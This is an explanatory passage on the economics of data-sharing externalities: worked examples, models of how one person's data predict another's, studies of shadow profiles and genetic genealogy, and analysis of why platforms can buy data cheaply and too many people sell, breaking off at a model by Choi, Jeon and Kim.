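# Data-sharing externalities: why individually rational opt-in choices can be socially inefficient

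## What an opt-in choice leaves out

Firms collect data about the people who use their websites, apps and shops, and use the data to choose advertisements, set prices and design products. Often they must ask first. For example, the European Union's e-Privacy Directive requires a firm to get a user's consent before it tracks her with cookies (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, California's Consumer Privacy Act and Apple's policy on app tracking also give consumers more control over what firms collect. An *opt-in choice* is a consumer's decision whether to let a firm collect or use her data, with no sharing as the default.

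Letting a shopper decide whether to share her data makes sense if the decision affects only her and the firm, but it usually affects other people too. A firm also learns from her purchases about shoppers who resemble her, and a firm that has learned from many shoppers may change what it offers to all of them. A *data externality* is the effect of one person's data sharing on other people's welfare, which the sharer neither pays for nor is paid for. The *private return* to sharing is the net benefit to the person who shares, while the *social return* is the net benefit to everyone affected, including her. Because she decides based on the private return, the number of people who share can be too high or too low for the group.

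### An example with 100 people

Suppose the firm behind a shopping app asks each of its 100 users for permission to use her purchase history. A user who agrees gains 3, as a payment or a better service, and loses 1 in privacy. Sharing her data also causes a loss of 0.05 to each of the other 99 users, whether or not they agree to share theirs.

Each person shares because the benefit of 3 exceeds their own cost of 1. But each also bears the cost of the other 99 people's sharing, which is 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, and ends with 3 − 1 − 4.95 = −2.95. If nobody had shared, each would have ended with 0.

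No one can fix this by refusing alone. Someone who does gives up the gain of 3, keeps her 1 of privacy and still bears the 4.95, so she ends with −4.95 instead of −2.95. Universal sharing is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only her own. It is the only one here, because sharing leaves each person 2 better off than refusing, however many others share. All 100 would be better off if everyone refused, but even if they promised each other to do so, each would still gain 2 by breaking the promise.

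The people who refuse to share are the first to lose. When 41 people share, each of them loses 2 because of the other 40, which offsets their gain from sharing, while each of the 59 who refused loses 2.05. With fewer sharers, the sharers come out ahead and only the refusers lose.

In a review of the theory, *The Platform Dimension of Digital Privacy*, Bonatti (2023) defines the data externality on a consumer as her surplus when everyone else reveals data and she withholds hers, minus her surplus when nobody reveals any. In the example, this is −4.95 − 0 = −4.95. She bears this loss whether or not she opts in, so it does not enter her decision.

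Different numbers give different verdicts:

| Gain from sharing | Own privacy loss | Effect on each other person | Each person's choice | Each person's result if all share | Best for the 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.05 | Share | −2.95 | Nobody shares |
| 3 | 1 | −0.01 | Share | 1.01 | Everyone shares |
| 3 | 1 | +0.05 | Share | 6.95 | Everyone shares |
| 1 | 3 | +0.05 | Refuse | 2.95 | Everyone shares |

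With a spillover of −0.01, people who share harm one another, but too little to make sharing a mistake for the group. An externality causes inefficiency only when it is large enough to make the best choice for the group differ from the one that private returns favour. The same holds for benefits. Changing the spillover from −0.05 to +0.05 does not change behaviour, because everyone was going to share anyway. When the spillover is positive, too few people share only if sharing is a private loss, as in the last row. In that case everyone refuses and ends with 0, although each would have had 2.95 if all had agreed.

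In practice, sharing one person's data can help or harm others. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) gives an example of each. Location data can be beneficial because one driver's position helps nearby drivers avoid traffic, while price discrimination (charging customers different prices for the same thing) can be harmful. The effect can also differ between customers in the same market. In a model from *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026), a firm passes data about one customer to a second seller, who then revises the prices it quotes to similar customers. Some of them lose a low price they were already getting, while some who faced a high price get a discount.

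### Good for consumers, or good for everyone

The table leaves out the firm's profit. Suppose that in the original example the firm earns 5 on each person's data, after paying for whatever it gives them in return. If everyone shares, consumers together lose 295 and the firm gains 500, so the total surplus rises by 205. The *social optimum*, the sharing pattern that maximises the total surplus of consumers and firms, is therefore for everyone to share. The *consumer optimum*, which maximises total consumer surplus alone, is for no one to share, and universal sharing is the worst outcome by that standard. If the firm earned only 2 per person, its gain of 200 would be smaller than the consumers' loss of 295, and no sharing would be best by both standards.

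Payments from the firm to consumers change consumer welfare but not total welfare. If the 3 each person receives is cash and the firm raises it to 4, its profit per person falls from 5 to 4. The consumers' combined loss shrinks from 295 to 195, and the total gain stays at 205.

The literature uses both standards, so a finding of "too much sharing" should be reported with the standard used. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) add up the payoffs of users and platform, and prices drop out of the sum for the reason just given. In *Personalization and Privacy Choice*, Rhodes and Zhou (2025) compare the equilibrium with the consumer optimum. A regulator charged with protecting consumers might well prefer the consumer standard, but sharing that falls short of the consumer optimum can still raise total surplus.

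### The benchmark without spillovers

If one person's data revealed nothing about anyone else and did not change anyone else's offers, an ordinary market for data would work well. In a simple example, a firm gains 1 from each unit of information about a person, and she loses *v*, her value of privacy. If *v* is 0.6, any price between 0.6 and 1 leaves both better off, and she sells. If *v* is 1.4, no price suits both, and she keeps her data. People sell if and only if the buyer values their information more than they value hiding it, which is also socially optimal. Acemoglu and colleagues use this case as their benchmark and note that a simple system of prices is enough to achieve the optimum.

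This reasoning follows the Coase theorem, which holds that when rights are clear and bargaining costs are low, the parties will strike every deal that raises their joint surplus. Bonatti observes that many scholars have used it to argue that giving consumers ownership of their data is enough. The argument has weaknesses even for a single consumer. If a platform is her only way to reach a seller, she will join whenever that is better than not buying, even if she would have preferred to buy anonymously. And because people reveal most of their data through behaviour, a consumer who expects a firm to use her purchases against her may change what she buys. A genuine opt-in choice addresses the first problem, since she can refuse and still shop, but it does not stop her from distorting her behaviour once she has agreed.

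A second consumer creates a different problem. The price that persuades the first to sell her data covers her own loss of privacy, but not what the firm learns from it about the second, who is not a party to the sale and may have a *v* far above 1.

### Three routes from one person to another

First, a firm can use one person's data to make predictions about another. MacCarthy (2010), in *New Directions in Privacy*, borrows an example from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. A customer gives a website her demographic details and postal code, and buys expensive goods of low quality. When a visitor with similar details arrives, the site puts him in the same category and shows him only goods of that kind, although he has bought nothing there. MacCarthy stresses that the inference itself is neutral, since an online bookshop that recommends detective novels on the same basis may be helping its customer.

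The best-known case is that of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to a column by Acemoglu and colleagues on the economics website VoxEU, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app, and the company was eventually able to infer detailed information about more than 50 million people. The app also read its users' news feeds and messages, so the company learned some things about their friends directly rather than inferring them from statistical resemblance.

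Sharing data can also harm other people by changing the offers they receive, even if the firm learns nothing about them. A shop might post a list price for everyone and send discounts to customers whose data it holds. A higher list price drives away some anonymous buyers, but it also leaves more room to tailor the discounts. In Rhodes and Zhou's model, the list price therefore rises as more people share, and anonymous customers pay more. Rhodes and Zhou call this effect the *privacy-choice externality*. Each consumer's tastes in the model are independent of everyone else's, so the effect does not depend on using one person's data to predict another's tastes.

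Finally, a firm can draw conclusions from a person's refusal to share data. If non-smokers readily tell an insurer that they do not smoke, the insurer will take silence as a sign of smoking. Their disclosure therefore makes staying silent less valuable to others. This effect requires that people who refuse differ, on average, from people who agree in the trait the firm wants to know about. Rhodes and Zhou rule it out by assuming that people decide about their data before they learn their tastes in a particular market. That assumption is plausible for a general tracking setting but much less so for a question on an insurance form.

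Opt-in choices can be socially inefficient even when nobody makes a mistake. Much of the policy debate concerns the mistakes people do make about privacy. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many people click "I agree" on whatever a website displays. Reading the notices would hardly be practical. MacCarthy cites a Carnegie Mellon University estimate that the time needed to read online privacy notices would cost the American economy $781 billion a year. Defaults matter too, since few people change them. Clearer notices and better defaults could help with all of this, but they would achieve nothing in the 100-person example, because everyone there already knows every number and would make the same choice if sharing were the default. MacCarthy compares the person who shares to a firm that pollutes, which has not miscalculated but leaves others to bear part of the harm.

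### How the idea developed

The economics of privacy began with the narrower question of whether the law should let people conceal facts about themselves. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Posner treated privacy largely as concealment, often with the aim of misleading others. He considered giving people saleable rights in their personal information, so that voluntary exchange would put it to its most valuable use, but thought the merits depended on the kind of information and the cost of making deals. He thought a magazine, for instance, should be free to sell its subscriber list, because asking every subscriber would cost a great deal relative to the list's value and the sale does subscribers little harm. Posner compares the effects on the subscribers and the buyer, but leaves out people who resemble the subscribers, about whom the buyer may also learn something.

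George Stigler, another Chicago economist, contributed to *The Law and Economics of Privacy* (1980), a journal issue that Posner introduced. Jack Hirshleifer, writing in the same issue, thought the field's pioneers were hostile to privacy. But in a working paper for the US Federal Communications Commission, Brown and Gordon (1980) had already left room for a different argument. They held that government had a compelling reason to intervene only where markets could not work, and they listed external effects first among such cases.

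When later writers did discuss externalities, they mostly meant the harm a company does to people by taking their data without paying. MacCarthy attributes this view to Hal Varian and Peter Swire, and its natural remedy is a property right in one's own data. MacCarthy's "negative privacy externalities" are instead harms that some consumers impose on others by disclosing data. Even if everyone owns their data, reads a clear notice and shares only with explicit consent, people who decline can still suffer from what others disclose. MacCarthy's paper has no formal model, but it already describes all three routes. In one example, better marketing data allow a specialist newsletter to draw away part of a general newspaper's audience, and the newspaper's readers then pay more.

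*Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) treats the problem as one of contributing to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it and so gives each of them a reason to leave the effort to others. In the 100-person example, refusing to share is a contribution because the refuser gives up 2 and spares the others a combined loss of 4.95. The comparison also suggests a reason to doubt the bleak prediction, since people in laboratory public-goods experiments cooperate well above the rate that standard theory predicts. Fairfield and Engel point out that communication, framing and sanctions can help groups sustain this cooperation. Evidence is needed on whether people show the same restraint with their data.

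Formal models followed between 2019 and 2022. Jay Pil Choi, Doh-Shin Jeon and Byung-Cheol Kim (2019) assumed a privacy cost that depends on how many people share, much as the 0.05 does here. Acemoglu and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues replaced that assumption with explicit statistical models, in which the size of the spillover depends on how closely one person's data are correlated with another's. Acemoglu and colleagues credit MacCarthy, danah boyd, and Fairfield and Engel with the first work they know of on externalities in data sharing.

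## How one person's data predict another person

Acemoglu and colleagues derive the size of the spillover, which was assumed in the 100-person example. The two-person version of their model is small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a firm wants to know how much two of its customers, Ann and Ben, like strong coffee. A person's *type* is the fact about her that a firm wants to predict. Here it is a taste, but it could be her risk or the most she would pay. Ann's type is X₁ and Ben's is X₂. Each is a difference from the population average, so its mean is 0. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is *r*.

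The firm cannot observe a type directly. If Ann shares her data, the firm sees S₁ = X₁ + Z₁, where Z₁ is noise with variance 1 (for example, from buying strong coffee for a guest). Ben's data are S₂ = X₂ + Z₂. The two noise terms are independent of each other and of both types, and all the variables are normally distributed.

Without any data, the firm's best estimate of Ann's type is the average, 0, and the mean squared error of that estimate is 1. *Leaked information* is the amount by which all the data a firm holds reduce the mean squared error of its best estimate of a person's type. In this example, leaked information ranges from 0, when the firm knows only the average, to 1, when it knows Ann's type exactly.

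### What leaks about Ann

For normally distributed variables, a signal reduces the mean squared error in predicting a person's type by the square of its covariance with that type, divided by the signal's variance.

If only Ann shares, her signal has a covariance of 1 with her type and a variance of 2, with 1 from her type and 1 from the noise, so the leaked information about her is 1²/2 = 1/2.

If only Ben shares, his signal has a covariance of *r* with Ann's type and a variance of 2, so the information leaked about Ann is r²/2. Because *r* is squared, a customer whose tastes are reliably the opposite of Ann's reveals as much about her as one whose tastes reliably match. A weak resemblance reveals very little, and if *r* is 0.2, the leak is only 0.02.

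If both share, it is easiest to start with Ben's data and then add Ann's. Ben's data leave the firm with a mean squared error of V = 1 − r²/2. Measured against what the firm now expects, Ann's signal has a covariance of V with her type and a variance of V + 1. Her own data therefore add

V² / (V + 1) = (2 − r²)² / (2(4 − r²)).

| Correlation *r* | Leaks about Ann from Ben's data alone | Ann's own data add | Total if both share |
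|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.408 | 0.533 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.275 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the firm learns 0.32 about Ann without her consent. Opting in would add only 0.275, which is less than half of what the firm would then know about her. With no correlation, the firm would learn about Ann only if she opted in.

Leaked information never falls when more people share, because the firm can always ignore data that do not help. This property is called *monotonicity*. In the third row, leaked information rises from 0 to 0.32 to 0.595. *Submodularity* means that one person's data add less new information the more data others have already shared. Ann's data add 0.5 if Ben does not share and 0.275 if he does. This is because V²/(V + 1) shrinks as V does, and other people's data can only lower V. Submodularity also means that Ann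 will accept a lower price for her data once Ben has shared.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove both properties for any number of people, but their submodularity result covers only the information a person's own data add about that person. A third person's data can become more useful for predicting Ann after Ben has shared his. Suppose Ben's taste is an equal blend of Ann's and Cara's, which are unrelated to each other. Cara's data alone reveal nothing about Ann. But once the firm has Ben's data, Cara's data help it estimate how much of his taste he shares with Cara and how much with Ann, and leaked information about Ann rises from 0.25 to 0.286.

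Weak correlations reveal more about a person when many others share their data. If *k* other people share, and every two people's types have a correlation of *r*, the same rule gives a leak about Ann of kr²/(2 + (k − 1)r). At a correlation of 0.8, three other people reveal 0.53, more than Ann's own data would reveal alone. At a correlation of 0.2, one person reveals 0.02 and a hundred people reveal 0.18. The leak cannot rise above *r* however many people share, because the rest of Ann's taste is unrelated to anyone else's.

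### A shared taste or a shared error

So far each person's noise has been independent. *The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) contrasts two simple data structures in which other people's data play opposite roles.

In one case, consumers have the same taste, but each person's data measure it with some noise. For example, everyone might like a new coffee equally, but each person's purchases show only imperfectly how much. With data from enough other customers, the firm can average out the noise and learn the common taste without Ann's data, so their data are *substitutable* for hers.

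In the other, consumers have individual tastes and a common error. Ann's liking for the coffee is unrelated to anyone else's, but a promotion has raised everybody's purchases by an amount the firm does not know. Other customers' data show how strong the promotion was, so the firm can subtract its effect from Ann's purchases to learn how much she likes the coffee. Their data are *complementary* to hers because they are informative about her taste only when combined with her own.

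With all variances again equal to 1, the leaks about Ann are as follows:

| Other people who share | Common taste: leaks without Ann's data | Common taste: Ann's data add | Common error: leaks without Ann's data | Common error: Ann's data add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.909 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 |

If Ann shares, the firm ends up knowing the same amount about her under either structure. If she refuses, she protects almost nothing when there is a common taste and 99 others share, but she protects herself completely when there is a common error. In that second case, other people's sharing affects her only if she shares too. The contrast is sharper when the common error is large. If its variance is 100 instead of 1, Ann's data alone leak about 0.01, but they leak 0.90 once nine others have shared.

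Real data probably mix the two. Bergemann and colleagues model this by giving both the taste and the error a common part and an individual part. With a large sample, the firm can average out individual errors to find the common taste and compare consumers to find the common error.

### Predicting people from others' data alone

Genetics offers an unusually clear example of substitution. At each point in the genome, a parent has two copies and passes one, chosen at random, to each child. One child's DNA therefore contains half of what the parents carry. Two children's DNA together contains three quarters of it on average, and three children's contains seven eighths. Each additional child adds half as much as the one before.

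van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues (2026), in *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, discuss how researchers use this fact to reconstruct the genotypes of parents who never gave a sample. Where two siblings have inherited nothing in common, all four parental copies are visible. Where they have inherited the same copies from both parents, only two are, and the researchers fill in the rest from population frequencies. Data from siblings alone reveal only the parents' combined genotype. But if one parent has also given a sample, the researchers can attribute what remains to the other, who may be someone they invited and who said no. van de Weijer and colleagues argue that they need that parent's consent.

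Tastes and opinions do not follow Mendel's laws, so the size of the spillover has to be estimated from data. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) studied about 30.9 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most often. It estimated that an ideal algorithm could guess a user's next word about 53% of the time from the user's own earlier posts, and just as often from the earlier posts of eight or nine contacts alone.

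Bagrow and colleagues then extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts. The maximum accuracy was 60.8% with contacts' posts alone and 64.0% with the user's posts as well, so contacts could provide 95% of the achievable accuracy. That figure overstates how much friends reveal, because posts from random users still gave a maximum of 51.2%, since people write the same language and discuss the same news. Real contacts raised the maximum by 9.6 percentage points, and the user's own posts raised it by another 3.2.

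These are upper limits on what an algorithm could do, and Bagrow and colleagues did not build one that reaches them. They also used each user's own posts to identify her contacts. If she had never joined, the platform would have had to identify them some other way, and they might have written different things without her to reply to.

Another way is through address books. When users let a social network read their contact lists, it learns the names and email addresses of people who have no account, and who their friends are. A profile of a non-user that a company builds from users' data is called a *shadow profile*. In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigöl, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) tested whether such profiles could work. They divided the users of a social network into insiders and people they treated as non-users. They then varied the fraction of insiders who shared contact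 lists, and tried to predict the sexual orientation of the supposed non-users from their links to insiders.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, replaced this artificial division with the real growth history of Friendster, a social network that has since closed, and tested what the site could have predicted about people before they joined. According to Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, the sample was the first 20 million users, 3 million of whom had public profile information. Users' data predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who were not yet members. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contact lists, and each effect strengthened the other. One more user sharing a contact list could therefore improve predictions more on a large network than on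 a small one.

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, studied 1,017 randomly chosen Twitter users and 68,447 of their contacts. They tried to predict where each user lived by picking the most common city among contacts who had joined earlier and had posted from Twitter's mobile app, which they took as a sign of having shared a contact list. The median error was about 68 km, against about 6,300 km for a randomised comparison, according to a project page, *Collective Aspects of Privacy*. Biographical details were harder to infer.

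None of this proves that platforms build such profiles. Garcia says the same in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, but notes that platforms have the data and computing power to do so.

### Using others' data to interpret a person's own

Other studies come closer to the common-error case, since the firm needs something from the person herself before other people's data become useful.

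Facebook can track visits to any website that carries its "Like" or "Share" button, even if the visitor has no account and never clicks on it. *Facebook Shadow Profiles* (Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues, 2022) combined the 2016 desktop browsing records of about 5,000 Americans with data on which sites had these buttons. Facebook could track 41% of its users' browsing time and 38% of non-users'. Facebook users tell the company things like their age and education, so it can learn which browsing habits go with which traits and then infer these traits from the browsing of people who have told it nothing.

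To imitate this, Aguiar and colleagues trained a model on 3,747 Facebook users and tested it on 1,106 non-users. The table gives the probability that the model scores a random person with the trait higher than a random person without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Trait | Facebook users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Children in the household | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Higher education | 0.74 | 0.68 |
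| Female | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| High income | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Aged 35 to 45 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The spillover is real but uneven. The model did no better than a coin toss at classifying whether or not a non-user had a high income. Facebook itself would probably do better, since it has far more data. But some of the "non-users" may have had accounts, because the researchers counted anyone who did not visit Facebook on a desktop computer that year as a non-user. In this setting, staying off Facebook does not protect a person. Blocking the tracking would, but few people do it.

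Police can also identify someone from DNA left at a crime scene through relatives who have uploaded their own DNA to a database. Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, analysed data on 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative, which could in theory be enough to identify the person.

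A genetic database that covers 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of nearly any member, according to the review *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*. Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* puts the number needed for Americans of European descent at about 3 million. If Ann has 200 relatives who are third cousins or closer, and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, the probability that none of them is there is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Refusing DNA tests herself does not change this probability, because it depends on her relatives' choices.

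The databases have since grown, and by March 2026 they held more than 54 million DNA kits available for matching, nearly 30 million of them at AncestryDNA, according to *Database Sizes* by the genealogy blog thednageek (2026). The pool open to investigators is much smaller. GEDmatch, a public site they use, has about 2 million profiles, according to the review *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*.

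Finding a cousin is also only the first step in identifying someone. Another review, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* (2026), treats a match as a lead for investigators to follow up. Genealogists must then build a family tree that connects the matches to the unknown person. *FIGGsolver* (2026), which presents an algorithm to guide that work, calls it a key bottleneck and says recent changes at Ancestry.com have made it more cumbersome. The 60% figure is therefore the share of searches that produce a usable relative, and fewer searches will identify the person.

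### From accuracy to welfare

When a firm predicts something about a person who has not shared her data, her loss depends on both the accuracy of the prediction and *v*, her value of privacy. If only Ben shares and the correlation is 0.8, the firm gains 0.32 from what it learns about Ann. She loses 0.19 from the same prediction if her *v* is 0.6 and 0.45 if it is 1.4. None of these studies measures *v* or examines whether some people would welcome the prediction because it brings them better recommendations.

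They also do not observe what a company does with its predictions. A shop that wants to charge Ann more needs to know what she would pay, and her age or home city may not predict that well. Aguiar and colleagues leave open how much shadow profiles affect what people buy or what information they receive.

Most of the headline figures measure what other people's data reveal together. That is the right measure for judging how much Ann protects herself by refusing to share, but judging Ben's choice requires the effect of his data alone, given everyone else's. The two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 people have exactly the same taste and all share their data, with variances of 1 as before. If Ben withdrew, leaked information about each of the others would fall by about 0.000001, or about 0.001 for all of them combined. If all 1,000 withdrew, it would fall by 0.999 for each person.

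## Why the price of data falls and too many people sell

So far, Ann and Ben have decided whether to share their data without being offered anything in return. Acemoglu and colleagues add a platform, an online service that profits from predicting its users, which offers each user a price for her data. The price can be money or something in kind, such as a free service.

The platform moves first and can offer different people different prices. It knows everyone's value of privacy and how closely their types are correlated. All the users then accept or refuse at the same time, and none of them can bargain. The payoffs are:

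- A user who sells gets her price, minus *v* times all the information leaked about her.
- A user who refuses loses *v* times the information that leaks about her from other people's data.
- The platform gains 1 for each unit of information leaked about anyone, whether or not that person sold, and pays the prices.

Prices cancel when these payoffs are added, so total surplus is the sum over all users of (1 − *v*) times the information leaked about each. Leaked information raises total surplus if the person it describes has a *v* below 1 and lowers it if *v* is above 1, no matter whose data it came from.

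### What the platform pays for

Whatever leaks about Ann from Ben's data costs her the same whether she sells or refuses. She therefore needs compensation only for what her own data add. Because the platform makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it pays her exactly that:

p = v × (σ² − I)² / (σ² + 1 − I).

Here σ² is the variance of Ann's type and *I* is the information about her that leaks from other people's data. When σ² is 1, the fraction equals the earlier V²/(V + 1), with V = 1 − I. The price is higher when a person's type is harder to predict and lower when others have already revealed a lot about them.

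The formula also determines each user's payoff. A seller is no better off than if she had refused, so every user's payoff is −*v* × I, whether or not she sells. Only the platform gains from this market, and any user with a positive *v* loses if other people's data reveal something about her.

### Two people who sell at a loss

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a *v* of 1.5. The platform values their information less than they value hiding it, so total surplus is highest if neither sells. If their data are uncorrelated, neither does, because Ann would want 0.75 for data worth only 0.5 to the platform.

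At a correlation of 0.8, Ben's data alone leak 0.32 about Ann, and her own add 0.275. If she expects Ben to sell, she loses 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48 by refusing and 1.5 × 0.595 = 0.893 by selling, before any payment. She will therefore accept 0.413, the difference, and Ben will accept the same amount. The platform pays 0.826 for information worth 1.190 and keeps 0.365. Ann and Ben each end up with −0.48, and society loses 0.595.

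| Correlation *r* | Price each accepts if the other sells | Outcome | Each person's result | Platform's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.413 | Both sell | −0.48 | 0.365 | −0.595 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | Both sell | −0.61 | 0.588 | −0.627 |
| 1 | 0.250 | Both sell | −0.75 | 0.833 | −0.667 |

Caring more about privacy protects Ann and Ben only once they care a great deal. At a correlation of 0.8, the platform buys from both as long as their *v* is below 4/(2 − r²)², or about 2.16. As *v* rises from 1 to just below 2.16, the loss to society grows from zero to 1.38. Above 2.16, the data are too expensive for the platform, so nobody sells and there is no loss.

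Buying from two people can even cost less than buying from one. If the platform buys only Ann's data, no one else's data reveals anything about her, so it must pay her the full v/2. If it buys from both Ann and Ben, it pays v(2 − r²)²/(4 − r²) in total, which is less than v/2 when the correlation r exceeds about 0.85 (r² > (7 − √17)/4 ≈ 0.72). With r = 0.9 and v = 1.5, the platform pays 0.75 for Ann's data alone and 0.67 for hers and Ben's together.

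The effect is extreme in a large group. Suppose 100 people with a *v* of 1.5 have exactly the same taste. The platform would pay a total of 0.75 if one of them sold, 0.50 if two did, and 0.015 if all 100 did. In the last case, the 100 people would lose 148.5 in total and the platform would gain 99.

The prices people accept can therefore understate how much they value privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues note that many economists take people's willingness to hand over data for little or nothing as evidence that they care little about privacy. If Ann, whose *v* is 1.5, accepts 0.413 while the platform learns 0.595 about her, an observer might put her *v* at 0.413/0.595, or about 0.69, and wrongly conclude that the sale was efficient.

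### Both could also refuse

At a price of 0.413, it is also an equilibrium for both to refuse. If Ben refuses, nothing leaks about Ann unless she sells, and if she sells she would lose 0.75 from the leak, more than she would be paid. When both refuse, each ends with 0 instead of −0.48. Any price between 0.413 and 0.75 has two equilibria, one where both sell and one where both refuse.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever of these equilibria it prefers. Later models of data markets make similar assumptions, including *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) and Chen and Ke's *Data Externalities and Data Acquisition by Online Platforms* (2025). The result here depends heavily on this assumption. At a price of exactly 0.413, Ann is indifferent if Ben sells and loses 0.337 by selling if he refuses, so she has reason to hold out unless she is certain he will sell. If she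 thought he was equally likely to sell or refuse, she would want 0.581.

However, the platform can offer Ann slightly more than 0.75, which she will accept whatever she expects Ben to do, and offer Ben nothing. It then learns 0.5 about Ann and 0.32 about Ben, for a profit of about 0.07. Ann breaks even, Ben loses 0.48, and society loses 0.41. The market is still harmful, but less so, and it now closes once *v* exceeds 1.64 instead of 2.16.

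This tactic requires the platform to set a separate price for each person. If it had to offer both people the same price and could not rely on each expecting the other to sell, it would have to pay each of them just over 0.75. That is more than their information is worth, so it would buy nothing. The full loss of 0.595 therefore depends on people expecting others to sell, which is reasonable on an established platform where nearly everyone already shares, but much less so on a new one. A platform can also approach people one at a time, as the next section explains.

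### Who should sell, and who does

So far the social optimum has been for nobody to sell. When people value privacy differently, it usually involves some sharing. Ann should share if

Σ (1 − vⱼ) × Cov(X_Ann, Xⱼ)² ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everyone, including Ann herself. The covariances are those that remain once the platform has the data of everyone else who ought to share. Each squared covariance is proportional to what Ann's data add about person *j*, and 1 − vⱼ is what society gains or loses from each unit of it. (The published formula also divides each term by the variance of person *j*'s signal. The divisor should be the variance of Ann's own signal, which is the same in every term and so does not affect the sign.) If Ann is uncorrelated with everyone else, the condition reduces to the familiar one that her *v* be at most 1.

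Suppose Ann's *v* is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8 again. The best outcome and the market outcome then depend on Ben's *v*:

| Ben's *v* | Best for society | Total surplus | Market outcome | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Both share | 0.24 | Both sell | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | Only Ann shares | 0.09 | Both sell | 0 |
| 3 | Nobody shares | 0 | Only Ann sells | −0.39 |

Ann sells in every row, because the platform can always afford to buy from a person whose *v* is 1 or less. When Ben's *v* is 1.5, her sale lowers the price he will accept from 0.75 to 0.413. The platform then buys his data too, although total surplus would be higher if he kept them. When his *v* is 3, he refuses to sell but still loses 0.96 because of Ann's sale. When his *v* is 1.1, the market works well even though he values his privacy more than the platform gains from him, because his data also improve the prediction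 of Ann, which she hardly minds.

Acemoglu and colleagues generalise these results to any number of people. If nobody with a *v* above 1 is correlated with anyone else, the market is efficient. The others may still push down one another's prices, but this only moves money from them to the platform. If someone with a *v* above 1 is correlated with someone whose *v* is 1 or less, the market is inefficient whenever the high values are high enough. If people with a *v* above 1 are correlated only with one another, the market is inefficient when their values are moderate, as when both Ann and Ben had a *v* of 1.5. When their values are very high, their data is too expensive for the platform to buy, so no first sale pushes down the others' prices.

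### When closing the market would help

A market can fall short of the social optimum and still be better than no market. To find cases where it is worse, Acemoglu and colleagues compare the smallest possible loss to society from people with a *v* above 1 with the largest possible gain from people with a *v* of 1 or less. The loss is the sum of (v − 1) times what leaks about each person in the first group from the data of people who always sell. The gain is the sum of (1 − v) times what would leak about each person in the second group if everyone sold. If the loss is larger than the gain, total surplus is negative and closing the market would raise it. Because the test uses the smallest loss and the largest gain, a market can do more harm than good even when the test doesn't show it.

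A rougher version needs only the values of privacy and the covariances. For each person whose *v* is above 1, it uses a lower bound on what leaks about her. The bound is the sum of her squared covariances with the people who always sell, divided by one plus the largest row sum of absolute values in those people's covariance matrix. This version also assumes that the platform learns everything about the people who always sell, which overstates the gain.

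Their example has two communities of ten people each. Everyone in one community has a *v* of 0.9, and everyone in the other has a higher value, v_h. All variances are 1, and the correlation is 0.05 within each community and ρ between them. If ρ is 0.1, one seller's data leak only 0.005 about each member of the other community. If all ten people in a community sell, their data together leak about 0.041.

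Even so, the market does more harm than good once v_h passes about 2.2. If v_h is 3, nobody in the privacy-minded community sells, but sales by the other community create a surplus of 0.50 for its own members and a loss of 0.82 for the privacy-minded one. The cautious test detects the harm once v_h reaches about 2.25, and the rougher test only once it reaches 3.45. If ρ is 0.05, closing the market helps only once v_h reaches about 5.9.

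The gain is small in this example because the sellers' *v* of 0.9 is close to 1. If *v* were 0.5, the surplus on their own community would be five times as large, and v_h would have to exceed about 7 at a ρ of 0.1. Whether a real market should close therefore depends on the distribution of people's values of privacy, which the model takes as given.

### When everyone has the same privacy costs

Many of these results depend on differences in *v*. If everyone has the same *v*, the market fails only when *v* is in a middle range, which was 1 to 2.16 for Ann and Ben. In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) find a more general failure among consumers who have the same privacy costs and differ only in how much they like the service.

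In the model, a monopolist sells an online service, earns extra revenue from subscribers' data, and chooses which data to collect. Data range from harmless to very sensitive. Some kinds, such as genetic data, also reveal something about nonsubscribers, who then suffer a fraction ξ of a subscriber's privacy loss.

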